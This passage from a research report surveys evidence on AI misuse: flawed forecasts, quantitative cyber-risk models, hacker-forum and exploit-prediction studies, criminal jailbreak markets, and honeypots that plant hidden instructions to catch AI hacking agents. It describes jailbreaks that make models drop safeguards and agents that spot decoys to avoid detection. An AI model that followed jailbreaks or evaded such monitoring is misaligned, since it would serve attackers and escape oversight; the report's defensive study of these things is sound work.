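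Fact-checkers undoubtedly missed some fakes, particularly in private messages. But even if they caught only one AI fake in ten and all other misinformation, and AI fakes made up 1% of what they found, the true share would have been only about 9%. The experts were also ranking misinformation in general, over two years, so the election counts test only their concern about AI and voting.

The forecast correctly predicted the kind of misuse, which was an obvious one to expect in 2024, but it greatly overestimated the scale. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with GPT-3. Both forecasts had good reason to expect that language models would make propaganda cheaper to produce, but they seem to have assumed that the cost of writing was what held propagandists back. Getting people to read the material may always have been harder, in which case cheaper text wouldn't change much.

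In November 2026, Google again found state-backed groups using AI to create false identities and political content, according to Matthews. Forecasts about the scale of propaganda in 2024 may be of little use for predicting its scale in 2028, when both the models and the people using them will be better at producing it.

### Putting numbers on the risk

None of these forecasts shows how its conclusion follows from its assumptions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, is an attempt to do this with nine models, each for a different attack scenario. Each model divides the attack into steps taken from the ATT&CK catalogue and estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm from each success.

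The estimates depend on how well AI systems do on two tests of hacking skill. Cybench uses tasks from professional security competitions, and BountyBench uses flaws for which companies have paid rewards. Experts estimate how much a system with a given score would help with each part of the attack. In a Delphi study, they answer separately, see one another's answers and reasoning, and then revise their own. Language models playing the role of experts provide further estimates.

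As an invented example of the calculation, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 ransomware attacks a year. An attempt succeeds if an employee opens the email (50%), the malware gets past the company's defences (25%) and the criminals reach the important files (40%). Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of success, so 100 of the 2,000 attempts succeed each year. If each success costs the victim $200,000, the total is $20 million a year.

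If AI writes better emails, so that employees open 70% of them, the chance of success rises to 7%. If AI also attracts 20 more groups and lets each group make 30 attempts, there will be 252 successful attacks and $50.4 million in losses, about two and a half times as much as before. The additional attempts contribute most to the increase. A developer using this model might therefore limit how many targets an account can process, even if its classifiers can't recognise a well-written phishing email.

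Experts are uncertain, so they give ranges. A computer picks a value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. This is called Monte Carlo simulation, and the spread of possible losses it produces can be very wide. If the number of groups, the number of attempts and the chance of success are each 25% too high, the estimate will be almost double what it should be.

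The paper found that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, in ways that vary by scenario. Its figures forecast the scale of what attackers could achieve if models reached a certain score. They don't predict when that will happen or which group will act first.

So far the numbers rest mainly on judgement. Researchers could check the models by running them with AI left out and comparing the results with insurance claims or police records from earlier years. If a model can't reproduce ordinary ransomware losses, its forecasts of future losses shouldn't be trusted. Researchers could also replace some of the experts' estimates with measurements by having people attempt individual steps of an attack with and without AI.

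Testing the whole forecast would take longer, because the modellers would have to record a prediction for the coming year and then count the attacks. Victims often keep attacks secret, and defenders improve their systems in the meantime, so a mismatch between the prediction and the count could have several causes. Separate predictions for each step would show whether the experts had misjudged the emails, the malware or the number of criminals.

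The simulated experts need a separate test that uses only events from after the language model was trained. The model might reproduce earlier losses accurately because its training data described them, which would not show that it can forecast.

### Underestimated progress makes misuse forecasts stale

Even a well-built forecast of misuse goes out of date if models improve faster than the forecaster expected, and most people have underestimated how fast they improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with results. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but someone who assumed that whatever they predicted within six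 months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

One of Todd's own forecasts was out of date within four or five months. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He had been more optimistic than most, but the score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%. A misuse forecast that relied on similar assumptions would have been out of date for most of the period it covered.

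A threat analyst could easily repeat one of his mistakes. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not 12%. An analyst who sees AI agents succeed at 4% of attempted break-ins, up from 2%, may conclude that they are still useless, even though a few more doublings would make them dangerous.

Hacking skill has been particularly hard to predict. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts by 421 people for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts for several tests were close, but on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, they expected a rise from 35% to 62%, and the result was 82%. Some had ignored the trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest their models were good at attacking computers. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would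 raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons to "high" in 2025, which it did.

Cybench is one of the two tests that the quantitative model takes as inputs. A company that had used the model to plan for a system scoring 62% on Cybench might have made sound estimates for that system, but by December it would have faced a more capable one.

But people have overestimated some effects of AI on the world. The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Misuse depends on both what the technology can do and whether people find it worth the effort. This may be why forecasters overestimated the amount of propaganda in 2024 even though many people underestimated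 the technology.

The two errors partly cancel out, but analysts can't rely on that. They would probably do better to state which capability a forecast depends on, as the GPT-3 paper did when it warned that more reliable models could change its conclusion. Developers can then test each new model for that capability and revise the forecast when a model has it, without waiting for the first case of misuse.

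## Tests of early warning on conventional cyberattacks

Attacks on ordinary software leave much better records than misuse of language models does. Malware has names, software flaws have catalogue numbers, and security companies note when they first see an attack. Researchers can therefore check afterwards whether hacker forums and other public sources would have given a warning in time.

### Twenty years of hacker forums

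Paladini and colleagues probably ran the largest test of this kind. They collected 88 million posts by about three million people on 34 forums between January 2002 and April 2023, and about 75,000 security reports and news articles from 16 sources over the same period. They wanted to know whether a threat's name appeared first on the forums or in the reports.

Most forum posts are about video games, sport and other topics that don't interest defenders. A classifier trained on 1,200 labelled posts removed these and left nearly two million posts. The researchers then used DarkBERT, a language model specialised in hacker forum text, to pick out the names of malware, hacking groups and the like. On test sentences from the forums, about 82% of the names it picked out were correct, and it found about 85% of the names present. For each name that appeared in both the forum posts and the reports,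 the researchers compared the dates it first appeared in each.

Sixty-five percent of the names appeared on the forums first. Some matches must be false because the method compares words, not meanings. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 1,554 known names from a list kept by experts at an Italian telecoms company, and 63% of those appeared on the forums first.

The calculation leaves out threats that nobody mentioned on the forums and malware that somebody advertised but that never appeared in a report. The two-in-three figure is therefore neither the share of threats that the forums warned of nor the share of warnings that proved right. The forums also had about 26 relevant posts for every report, so a name had many more chances to appear there early.

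Agent Tesla, a program for secretly controlling someone else's Windows computer, is one of the paper's main examples. The researchers traced its release to a forum in 2014, and only forum users discussed it until security reports began to mention it, a lead time of about three years. But Paladini and colleagues also write that attackers had been using it since 2014, so the forum was at most a few months ahead of the first attacks. It was about six years ahead of the COVID-19 pandemic, when criminals spread Agent Tesla by phishing and security experts became particularly interested in it. A defender in 2014 would also have had to pick Agent Tesla out of everything else on offer, and the study extracted more than 55,000 names from the forums.

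DroidJack is a more convincing case. Its seller announced it in 2014, and attackers used it against Polish bank customers a few months later, so a bank that read the announcement could have prepared. The forums gave no early warning of EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency developed in secret and hackers leaked in April 2017. The flaw it used did not appear on the forums until it was being discussed worldwide.

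### How much of the decline is real

Paladini and colleagues also grouped the known names by the year in which they first appeared on a forum. Up to 2012, the median lead was between four and nine years. The lead then shrank steadily. The mean was 167 days for names first posted in 2015 and minus 160 days for 2016, neither reliably different from zero, and after 2017 it was clearly negative. They suggest that police pressure and private messaging apps led people to leave the forums, and that security companies got better at spotting new malware. They conclude that the old forums matter less than they used to.

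Some of this decline comes from the dates the data covers. The collection ends in April 2023, so a name first posted in January 2020 can lead its first report by at most a little over three years, but it can trail by up to 18 because the reports go back to 2002. A name first posted in December 2002 can lead by up to 20 years but trail by less than one. Statisticians call it censoring when a study ends before some of the events it counts have happened.

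The effect can be large. Suppose a name's first report was equally likely to fall on any day between January 2002 and April 2023, regardless of when the name was first posted. Names first posted in mid-2005 would then lead their reports by about seven years on average, and names first posted in mid-2020 would trail by almost eight. The average lead would turn negative in late 2012 even if nothing had changed on the forums. The real average turned negative about three years later, which suggests that the forums carried some early information, but doesn't show whether they carried less of it in 2020 than in 2010.

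The main analysis does not correct for this. A fairer comparison would count a name only if its first report came within two years of its first post, before or after, and would leave out names first posted before 2004 or after April 2021. Names from every year could then lead by as much as they could trail. The two-year limit would also keep a few old names from dominating the average. If the first forum post about a 2008 worm appears in 2020, that single 12-year lag cancels 12 warnings that each came a year early.

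Other evidence suggests that open forums have become less useful, though none of it is conclusive. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* that attackers have moved their most relevant discussions to places that are harder to reach. Two of them also worked on the 2024 study, so their opinion is hardly independent. Their experiment with DarkBot, a set of language model agents they built to join forum discussions and ask questions, is more informative. Over a week, the threads DarkBot joined gathered on average about four more items of threat intelligence than similar threads it left alone. At least some forum users evidently know more than they post unprompted, and an analyst who only reads the forums would miss it.

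Paladini and colleagues also studied only English-language discussions. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2026), in *Crime VIP*, argue that research on open, mostly English forums gives a biased picture, because serious criminals gather where newcomers need an invitation or have to pay. They copied one such forum, where 72% of the posts are in Russian. Posting there peaked in March 2017, fell somewhat over the next two years and has been stable since, so that forum, at least, has not emptied out. Copying it took five years, because the researchers had a single account and had to browse slowly enough to pass for a human reader.

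### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Software flaws make a cleaner test than malware names. Each publicly disclosed flaw gets a number in a catalogue called CVE, and researchers can later check whether anyone exploited it, meaning used it in an attack. A good forecast would help companies decide which flaws to fix first, since they can't fix them all at once and attackers exploit only a small fraction. Companies usually rely on CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10 that rates how damaging and how easy an attack would be but doesn't measure how likely one is.

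Researchers in this field report precision and recall, which correspond to two of the yardsticks introduced earlier. Precision is the share of warnings that prove right, and recall is the share of exploited flaws for which there was a warning.

Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, tried to get early warning of attacks from Twitter, where security staff, hackers and victims discuss new flaws. They collected tweets from February 2014 to January 2015 covering 5,865 newly disclosed flaws. The security company Symantec had recorded real attacks on 77 of these, or 1.3%. Predictions based on severity scores alone had a precision of less than 9% at any threshold. The researchers trained a program on the wording of the tweets, who had posted them, and facts about each flaw. It reached 45% precision, with a median lead of two days over Symantec's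 first record of the attack.

For Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, the program issued a warning three hours after the first tweet. Attacks first appeared 21 hours after the disclosure, and Symantec published a way to detect them two days after the first tweet. But in about a fifth of the cases, no early warning was possible because the first tweet came after Symantec's record.

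The two-day lead is also only over Symantec, and attackers may have been using the flaws earlier. Symantec had no security product for Linux, so its records missed most attacks on Linux. The study counted one Linux flaw as unexploited even though attackers were known to be using it, and it scored the program's correct warnings about such flaws as false alarms.

Attackers could also have deceived the program. In a simulation, an adversary used 15,000 fake accounts to send more than 300,000 misleading tweets. The program's precision fell to about 20% when the accounts imitated real users well. That many accounts cost less than $300 at the time, not counting any effort to make them look genuine. Any warning system that monitors places where attackers can post has the same weakness.

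### Tests that make forecasts look better than they are

Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data*, reviewed earlier studies and found that most had made the problem easier than it is. Sabottke and colleagues had randomly split the software flaws into halves for training and testing, so the program could learn from flaws disclosed in December and then "predict" what had happened the previous March. Other researchers had tested on data in which half of the flaws were exploited, when the true share is a few per cent. Many flaws are also already under attack on the day they become public, so identifying them as exploited isn't forecasting.

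Almukaynizi's doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University avoided the first two problems in its main test by training a program on older flaws, testing it on newer ones and keeping the true proportion of exploited flaws. The program combined official descriptions of flaws from 2015 and 2016 with published demonstrations of attacks, a commercial list of flaws, and posts from more than 120 sites on the dark web and other restricted parts of the internet. Attackers had exploited 1.2% of the flaws in this test. At one setting, the program had a precision of 45% and a recall of 35%. At a looser setting, it caught 90% of the exploited flaws and wrongly flagged 13% of the others.

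The looser setting sounds excellent. The comparison below shows how the two settings would perform on 10,000 flaws, of which attackers exploit 120, alongside a forecaster who always predicts that no flaw will be exploited.

| Forecaster | Warnings | Correct warnings | Exploited flaws missed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing will happen" | 0 | 0 | 120 | none | 0% | 98.8% |
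| Looser setting | 1,392 | 108 | 12 | 8% | 90% | 87.0% |
| Stricter setting | 93 | 42 | 78 | 45% | 35% | 98.7% |

The useless forecaster scores highest on accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, because they were right about the 9,880 flaws that nobody exploited. The looser setting has a precision of only 8%, because the 13% of harmless flaws it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of dangerous flaws it catches. In a test set where half of the flaws were exploited, the same program would have a precision of 87%. Readers should probably ignore a high accuracy for predicting a rare event until they know how rare the event was.

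Dark-web posts contributed less to these results than one might expect. They mentioned only 52 of the 306 exploited flaws, some for the first time more than three months after the attacks. Among the newer flaws used for testing, only four had been both exploited and mentioned on the dark web. That was too few to measure what the posts added, so Almukaynizi went back to mixing past and future data, which gave 32 such flaws. The program found 12 of them with or without the posts, but adding the posts cut its false alarms from about 40 to about six. That would save a security team a lot of work, if it holds up when the program predicts later attacks from earlier data only.

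Attackers also exploited a larger share of the flaws mentioned in Russian (six of 13) than of those mentioned in English (about one in eight). Six is a very small number, but the difference is consistent with the complaint that researchers have been reading the wrong forums.

Predicting whether anyone will write a working attack for a flaw is easier, and the scores are much better. Dark Reading (2022) describes a university model that does this with 86% precision and 60% recall. But most working attacks are never used. In Almukaynizi's data, attackers went on to exploit only about 4.5% of the flaws that had a published demonstration. Similarly, showing that a language model can help with a crime doesn't show that criminals will use it that way.

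### Forecasting for the next 30 days

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives many security teams a daily forecast of the probability that attackers will exploit each software flaw within the next 30 days. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, which announced the fourth version in March 2025, compares it with the common rule of repairing every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more. That rule covers about 75% of the flaws that attackers exploit in the following month, but a team that followed it would have to repair about 121,000 of the roughly 239,000 listed flaws, only 6% of which attackers exploit in that month. A team that followed EPSS would cover about the same share of exploited flaws by repairing some 14,000, of which attackers exploit 47%.

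This is also a proper forecast. Empirical Security took the scores for 1 February 2025, waited 30 days and counted the vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, according to its companion post, *EPSS*.

The figures are weaker evidence about new threats, however. EPSS records attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month. If these were new each time, attackers would get through the entire list in 20 months, so most must be flaws that attackers were already using. A forecaster can therefore do well by assuming that attackers will keep doing what works, as cybercrime researchers would expect. For defenders, early warning means predicting the first attack on a flaw, which is harder.

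*Introducing EPSS v4* also mentions that the third version had become slightly less accurate in the two years since its release. Such a slow decline is manageable if somebody keeps retraining the system. *Harnessing TI Feeds for Exploitation Detection* (2024) criticizes EPSS for relying on private data and not explaining its scores, so a security team can't easily tell whether a score fits its own situation.

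None of these systems predicts who will be attacked. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, took up that problem in a programme called CAUSE, which aimed to forecast attacks using unconventional signals from outside the targeted networks. Almukaynizi's dissertation includes a similar attempt for a single defence company. A program learned rules linking dark web activity to later attacks on the company, such as waves of malicious email, and it did better than the statistical models used for comparison. It could learn these rules only because the company had kept a dated log of attempted attacks.

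### What would carry over to language models

All these systems start from a list. EPSS ranks 239,000 flaws that somebody has already found, described and numbered, so it doesn't have to predict new kinds of attack. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways to misuse a language model. ATT&CK comes closest, but its entries are far broader than a single flaw. A forecast that broad, such as "someone will use a model to research targets", is true every day and so is no use as a warning.

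Language model misuse also lacks a good record of outcomes. Symantec's record was incomplete, but researchers knew roughly where the gaps were. An AI developer's record contains only the misuse the developer caught, so a forecasting system trained on it would predict what the developer's investigators tend to find.

The forum method is also limited, because it tracks product names. It could work for a criminal chatbot sold under a brand, much as it did for Agent Tesla. But somebody who writes fraudulent emails with ChatGPT has no new product to advertise, so there would be no new name to trace.

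False alarms would also far outnumber correct warnings if serious misuse of language models is rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a person preparing serious misuse. A warning system as good as Almukaynizi's at its looser setting would flag about 1,400 innocent accounts for every one it flagged correctly. A developer could use such a system to decide which accounts to examine more closely, but not which ones to close.

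The figures from conventional attacks may be going out of date. The Twitter and dark web studies come from a time when writing a working attack took skill and days of effort, so attackers left most flaws alone. Systems like exploit_agent, which Google found this autumn, turn published patches into attacks with little human help. If such systems become common, attackers could exploit many more flaws than the few per cent in these studies, and a forecasting system trained on the old rate would warn too rarely until it was retrained.

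## What outsiders can observe: criminal forums and decoy systems

Only an AI developer can read what people type into the models it hosts, so researchers and security companies have to look for misuse from outside. Some read what criminals write to one another on forums, and others set up fake servers and record who attacks them.

### Three years of forum threads about AI

Hughes and colleagues made the broadest search of the forums. They used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting a model to write software by describing what it should do). They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began in or after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The data end on 10 December 2025.

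That is too many threads to read closely, so the researchers first ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by similarity. It produced 122 topics, of which eleven were about AI, and these never had more than 100 threads a month. The real number of AI threads was probably higher, because the program only forms a topic from at least ten similar threads and leaves the rest unsorted. On six boards devoted to AI, it left 44% of the threads unsorted. This method would miss a new idea that only three people are discussing, which is what an analyst looking for early warning would care about most.

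The researchers then read 3,203 threads by hand. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions and spent about five hours browsing the sites to learn, as an ethnographer might, how members talk and what they respect.

The language model's selection was a poor guide to what people on the forums were doing. About a fifth of its threads were irrelevant, and the rest were so heavily about coding that they left out uses of AI that were far more common in the other samples. However, four-fifths of the threads came from a search for AI-assisted coding and hacking, which makes the researchers' finding of very little successful hacking more convincing.

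### Spam and scams before hacking

The people who got the most out of language models were already running high-volume, low-profit schemes. Some filled websites with text to climb Google's rankings and earn money from adverts. From 2024 they complained that chatbots and Google's AI summaries were taking their readers, and responded by generating even more pages. One user suggested scraping a directory of local doctors and having a model turn the entries into sentences to produce hundreds of pages. Others generated e-books to sell. Schemes like these often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

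Operators of fake social media accounts used models to make the accounts look less automated. Platforms recognise bots partly by their repetitive behaviour, so operators have always tried to vary it, and a model makes that easier. The operators still had to supervise the accounts closely to avoid bans.

Romance scammers on the forums used AI to talk to more people at once, to make conversations with a few promising targets more convincing, and to get fake profiles past identity checks. A user who sold sexual content under a false identity wrote in early 2025 that they replied with a cloned voice and, in rare cases, appeared on live video with a fake face. Others doubted that many people could make money this way. In late 2023, one user predicted that if 5,000 forum members tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

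Language models also helped with programming, but mainly for people who could already program, and mostly in their day jobs or hobby projects. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of the code was wrong, and ready-made criminal scripts were easier to use. When one user posted a tutorial on disguising malware with a model's help, another replied that a threat analyst would be done with such work in an hour. Hughes and colleagues found no market for agents that would run a criminal's servers or collect the money. They also found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw. The following spring, however, Google found a zero-day exploit apparently developed with AI, so the lack of such accounts on the forums had not meant that this kind of misuse was far off.

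The number of threads on a subject can also mislead. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined steadily, and Hughes and colleagues suggest this was because the method worked and people no longer needed advice. Discussion of criminal chatbots has also declined since early 2024, but they found almost no sign that those products were useful. An analyst who only counted threads could not tell which method had succeeded.

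### Evidence that safeguards slowed misuse

Early on, forum users often succeeded with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. After late 2024 they complained that new ones were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some began running open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. But they found these models slower and much less useful.

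Hughes and colleagues conclude that even safeguards people can get around add enough cost and trouble to hold back large-scale misuse by beginners. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Someone with a reliable jailbreak has a good reason not to post it, since the developer may be reading. The researchers suggest that a better measure is the price sellers charge for forbidden images made with jailbroken models. If safeguards are getting stronger, the price should rise.

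### Criminal chatbots: adverts and tests

Since 2023, sellers have advertised chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT as models built for crime, without safeguards. Forum users asked for free access and speculated about what the products could do, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. The apparent developers of one well-known product eventually wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and that anyone could get similar results from the free model it ran on.

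A smaller study by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette supports this. It covered 160 forum threads that security companies had collected. According to the summary by Hughes and colleagues, the threads were mostly about adopting or jailbreaking mainstream models, and custom-made criminal products had very little success.

Some criminal services did work. The same summary describes 2023 research by Lin and colleagues on 212 services selling access to jailbroken models. The researchers gained access and obtained phishing emails, fake websites and basic attack code. But all 212 services relied on eight underlying ones. An analyst who counted brands would have found about 26 products for every underlying system, and a company running one of the eight might have been able to cut off many sellers at once. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models of 2023 were much weaker than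 today's.

Talos, the security research group at the network company Cisco, tried to buy FraudGPT. Its seller advertised 25 features, including undetectable malware and a way to check stolen credit card numbers. After long negotiations, the seller gave the researchers a username and password that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency in return for a program to get past the login page. As far as the researchers could tell, there was no working product, and other victims confirmed that the seller had cheated them too. The researchers wrote that this sort of fraud is one reason many criminals misuse mainstream models instead.

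Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum posts up to April 2026, about four months after the Cambridge data end. Its examples come from English-language marketplaces, and the company did not test the sellers' claims. Apex AI supposedly writes malware that steals data. Leak Bazaar, a marketplace for stolen company files, supposedly uses machine learning to pick out the valuable ones. A seller of the attack tool Cobalt Strike advertised a version that connects to Claude, but Sophos thought the connection mainly added convenience. These adverts suggest that the "AI" label helps sell criminal software, but they are weak evidence of what the software can do.

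Job adverts are probably better evidence, because employers are offering money. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more forum users trying to hire or work with people who can use AI for crime. Some of these recruiters previously looked for programmers and social engineers. Other users sell access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through shared accounts or resold keys (passwords that let a program use a model). These sales fit the earlier finding that criminals mostly want the mainstream models.

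Forum users also get much of their information about AI crime from the news, and threads based on news reports don't give analysts early warning. A forum administrator started a discussion of an attack on Mexican government networks in which the attacker had used Claude, but the attack had already happened. Hughes and colleagues also found that most talk of deepfakes in fraud was about press reports.

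### Who is missing from the forums

CrimeBB is an archive of posts by people who talk openly to one another. The forums in the study are open to anyone, so they over-represent beginners, hobbyists and people with something to sell. State-backed groups have no reason to explain their plans to strangers, and professional criminals can buy from people they know.

Some of the conversation has probably moved to Telegram, Discord and YouTube. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but still expect a really useful method to reach the forums. A method that stops working once it becomes widely known is less likely to appear there. Forum users also complain that traffic is falling and that members post chatbot-written text to build a reputation, so counts of posts about AI may include some written by chatbots.

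Observers who read only one of a forum's languages can also miss whole topics. In *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums*, Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues (2026) examined 18 years of posts on an invite-only forum that uses both Russian and English. Eighty percent of the text was in Russian, and at most 30% of posters wrote in both languages. The researchers translated the Russian text, grouped the paragraphs by subject and compared the two languages. They found 306 topics that appeared only in Russian and 127 only in English.

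One Russian thread gave detailed instructions for getting past the password on a computer's start-up software. The only English discussion of the subject was a request for help. Other Russian threads explained how to behave during a police interrogation. About 18% of the Russian topics and 19% of the English ones had no counterpart in the other language, so Russian speakers were not necessarily more secretive. But the forum had much more Russian text than English, and an analyst who read only English would have missed most of it.

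Slang is a further obstacle, even in translation. For example, "hvnc" is a function in some malware, and it lets an attacker use the victim's computer remotely. Mischinger and colleagues could work out the meaning because the word kept appearing near "desktop", "login" and "connect". A search for standard technical terms might have missed it. Their study is not about AI, but searches for AI misuse can have the same problem. Hughes and colleagues searched for English words and product names, so a Russian thread that contained neither would not have matched.

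Sellers' exaggerations make criminal AI products look more capable than they are, while groups missing from the data make serious misuse look rarer than it is. We can't expect these biases to cancel out, because they concern different people.

### What a decoy server records

A honeypot is a computer or file that exists only so that attackers will find it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, trace the idea to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll, at an American laboratory, used bait to track a West German hacker. A honeypot can record where a connection came from, which passwords the visitor tried and which commands they typed. It shows what people do, including things they wouldn't discuss on a forum.

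Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that decoys produce almost no false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. This is largely true inside a company's private network, but on the open internet, search engines and security researchers constantly scan for machines, so a visit to a decoy doesn't prove bad intent.

A decoy also misses anyone who never comes across it. An attacker who has already chosen a bank as a target has no reason to visit a random server, and a fraudster who writes to victims through a dating app doesn't attack servers.

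### Looking for AI agents among millions of attacks

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy designed to distinguish AI agents from people and ordinary attack programs. Researchers at the non-profit Palisade Research set up fake servers at ten internet addresses, with a weakness in SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. Some of the servers had names that sounded like government defence sites. The servers displayed text containing hidden instructions for a language model, such as a request to run a particular meaningless command. An ordinary program can't understand the request, and a person would probably ignore it.

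They also measured how quickly each visitor replied. Their own test agents, which used GPT-4o, typically took 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed longer to read and type. A fast reply alone is weak evidence of an agent because ordinary attack programs are fast too. They therefore counted a visitor as a confirmed agent only if it both followed the instructions and replied quickly.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and eight potential AI agents. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it was more likely a person who had followed the instructions.

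Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed about 16.6 million interactions by December 2025, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 detections came from only seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues reported that interactions had passed 21 million by early 2026 but the number of agents had not changed. They took this as a sign that autonomous hacking agents existed but were not yet a significant force.

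However, agents may also have become harder to catch. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) says that developers increasingly train models to reject hidden instructions, which criminals also use to hijack other people's agents. It also cites a test in which a hacking agent correctly identified common decoys in 19% of cases, and in 97% when its prompt listed clues to look for.

Agents that recognise the decoy and leave could greatly reduce the count. Suppose 1,000 agents reach a decoy and half of those that stay follow its instructions. The operator will detect 405 agents if 19% recognise the decoy and leave, but only 15 if 97% do. Attacks could therefore increase greatly over several years while the count stays constant. The decoy was also not designed to detect people who ask a chatbot for advice and type the commands themselves, which may be a much more common form of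 misuse.

Pasquini and colleagues propose decoys that get an attacking agent to write something. Models have recognisable writing styles, so the text helps show which one is behind the attack. To get a password, for example, an agent might have to write a short record explaining why it needs access, as an employee would. This doesn't depend on the agent obeying hidden instructions. In experiments with 15 models, the researchers identified the right one about 90% of the time. The text was still useful evidence when they told agents to give a false name.

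This could show an AI developer that someone was using its model in an attack that looked harmless in the developer's own records. It would not identify the attacker, and the researchers have so far tested it only on agents they ran themselves.

### Decoys that imitate exposed AI models

Other decoys imitate language models. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, doesn't require a password by default. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports a search that found nearly 20,000 Ollama servers open to the internet. A stranger who finds one can use the owner's model for free. The model's developer has no record of that use, so this is one of the few places where an outsider can see more than an AI developer.

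GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its fake Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses accounted for 88% of them, all within 11 days from 28 December. Whoever controlled them tested more than 73 models with harmless messages such as "hi" and a question about how many states the United States has. GreyNoise thinks they were looking for badly configured servers that would give free access to paid models. Both addresses had long been used to attack known software flaws, so the company concluded that a professional attacker was making a list of targets.

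A second campaign used 62 IP addresses in 27 countries to try to make servers connect to outside computers. GreyNoise judged that the people behind it were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, although it looked like a coordinated attack. The company based both judgements on tools and past behaviour, because the sessions didn't show what anyone intended to do next.

Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys in a commercial cloud and on a university network for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. More than a fifth came from a single address, so the total is a poor measure of how many people were involved. About 79% of the interactions were only requests for the server's list of models or software version. Most of the actual prompts were simple tests, including almost 32,000 arithmetic problems. The decoys also recorded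 some real attacks, such as attempts to steal passwords or use the server to mine cryptocurrency.

Only 19 of some 56,000 requests to the decoy models were clearly toxic. This low number may reflect what the decoys could do more than what visitors wanted, because the decoys had no language model behind them. The simpler version returned fixed replies, and the better one could also do sums and repeat words. A criminal who wanted a phishing email would have found this out quickly and gone elsewhere. Visitors also sent 501 requests to download models with their refusals removed, which suggests more interest in misuse than the 19 toxic requests do.

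Elzer and colleagues report that a third project, HIVE-AI, imitated five AI services and recorded 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. Its traffic is hard to compare with that of their own project because the two imitated different services and ran for different lengths of time.

### What forums and decoys could have revealed early

Sexual images of real people made without their consent are probably the best example of what forum monitoring can anticipate. In spring 2023, a forum user offered to create an AI nude of any woman for $1, or 90 pictures for $75. In early 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made many such images, and some critics called for a ban on X, the social network it belongs to. The 2023 advert showed that people would pay for these images, so a developer could have predicted that a free generator with weak safeguards would attract many more users, though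 not which company would be involved or when. The advert came too late to warn of the first cases.

Decoys could have given some warning that people would steal access to models. GreyNoise saw the large-scale search for unprotected servers in December 2025, and Sophos later described people selling discounted access on forums. Nobody has shown that the sellers got their access through such servers, but a company that read about the search could have checked its own servers before anyone used them at its expense.

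Neither source was likely to reveal a state's espionage plans or how a scam syndicate trains its workers. Researchers sometimes learn about such operations from attackers' mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which investigators identified the attacker's model from session logs the attacker had accidentally left exposed. Google also found exploit_agent on an exposed server. Such discoveries can help the next victim, but nobody can plan them, and the attacker may already have been active for months.

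From mid-2025, forum users increasingly worried about losing programming work to AI, and late that year one freelance web developer wrote that they could no longer find clients. Hughes and colleagues think layoffs could push skilled developers into fraud, and that this may matter more than criminals' own use of AI. It is too early to check this warning, but police could test it by recording the previous jobs of people they arrest for cybercrime. If the researchers are right, the share of recently unemployed programmers among those arrested should rise over the next few years.

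## Statistics on banned accounts and the value of profiling attackers

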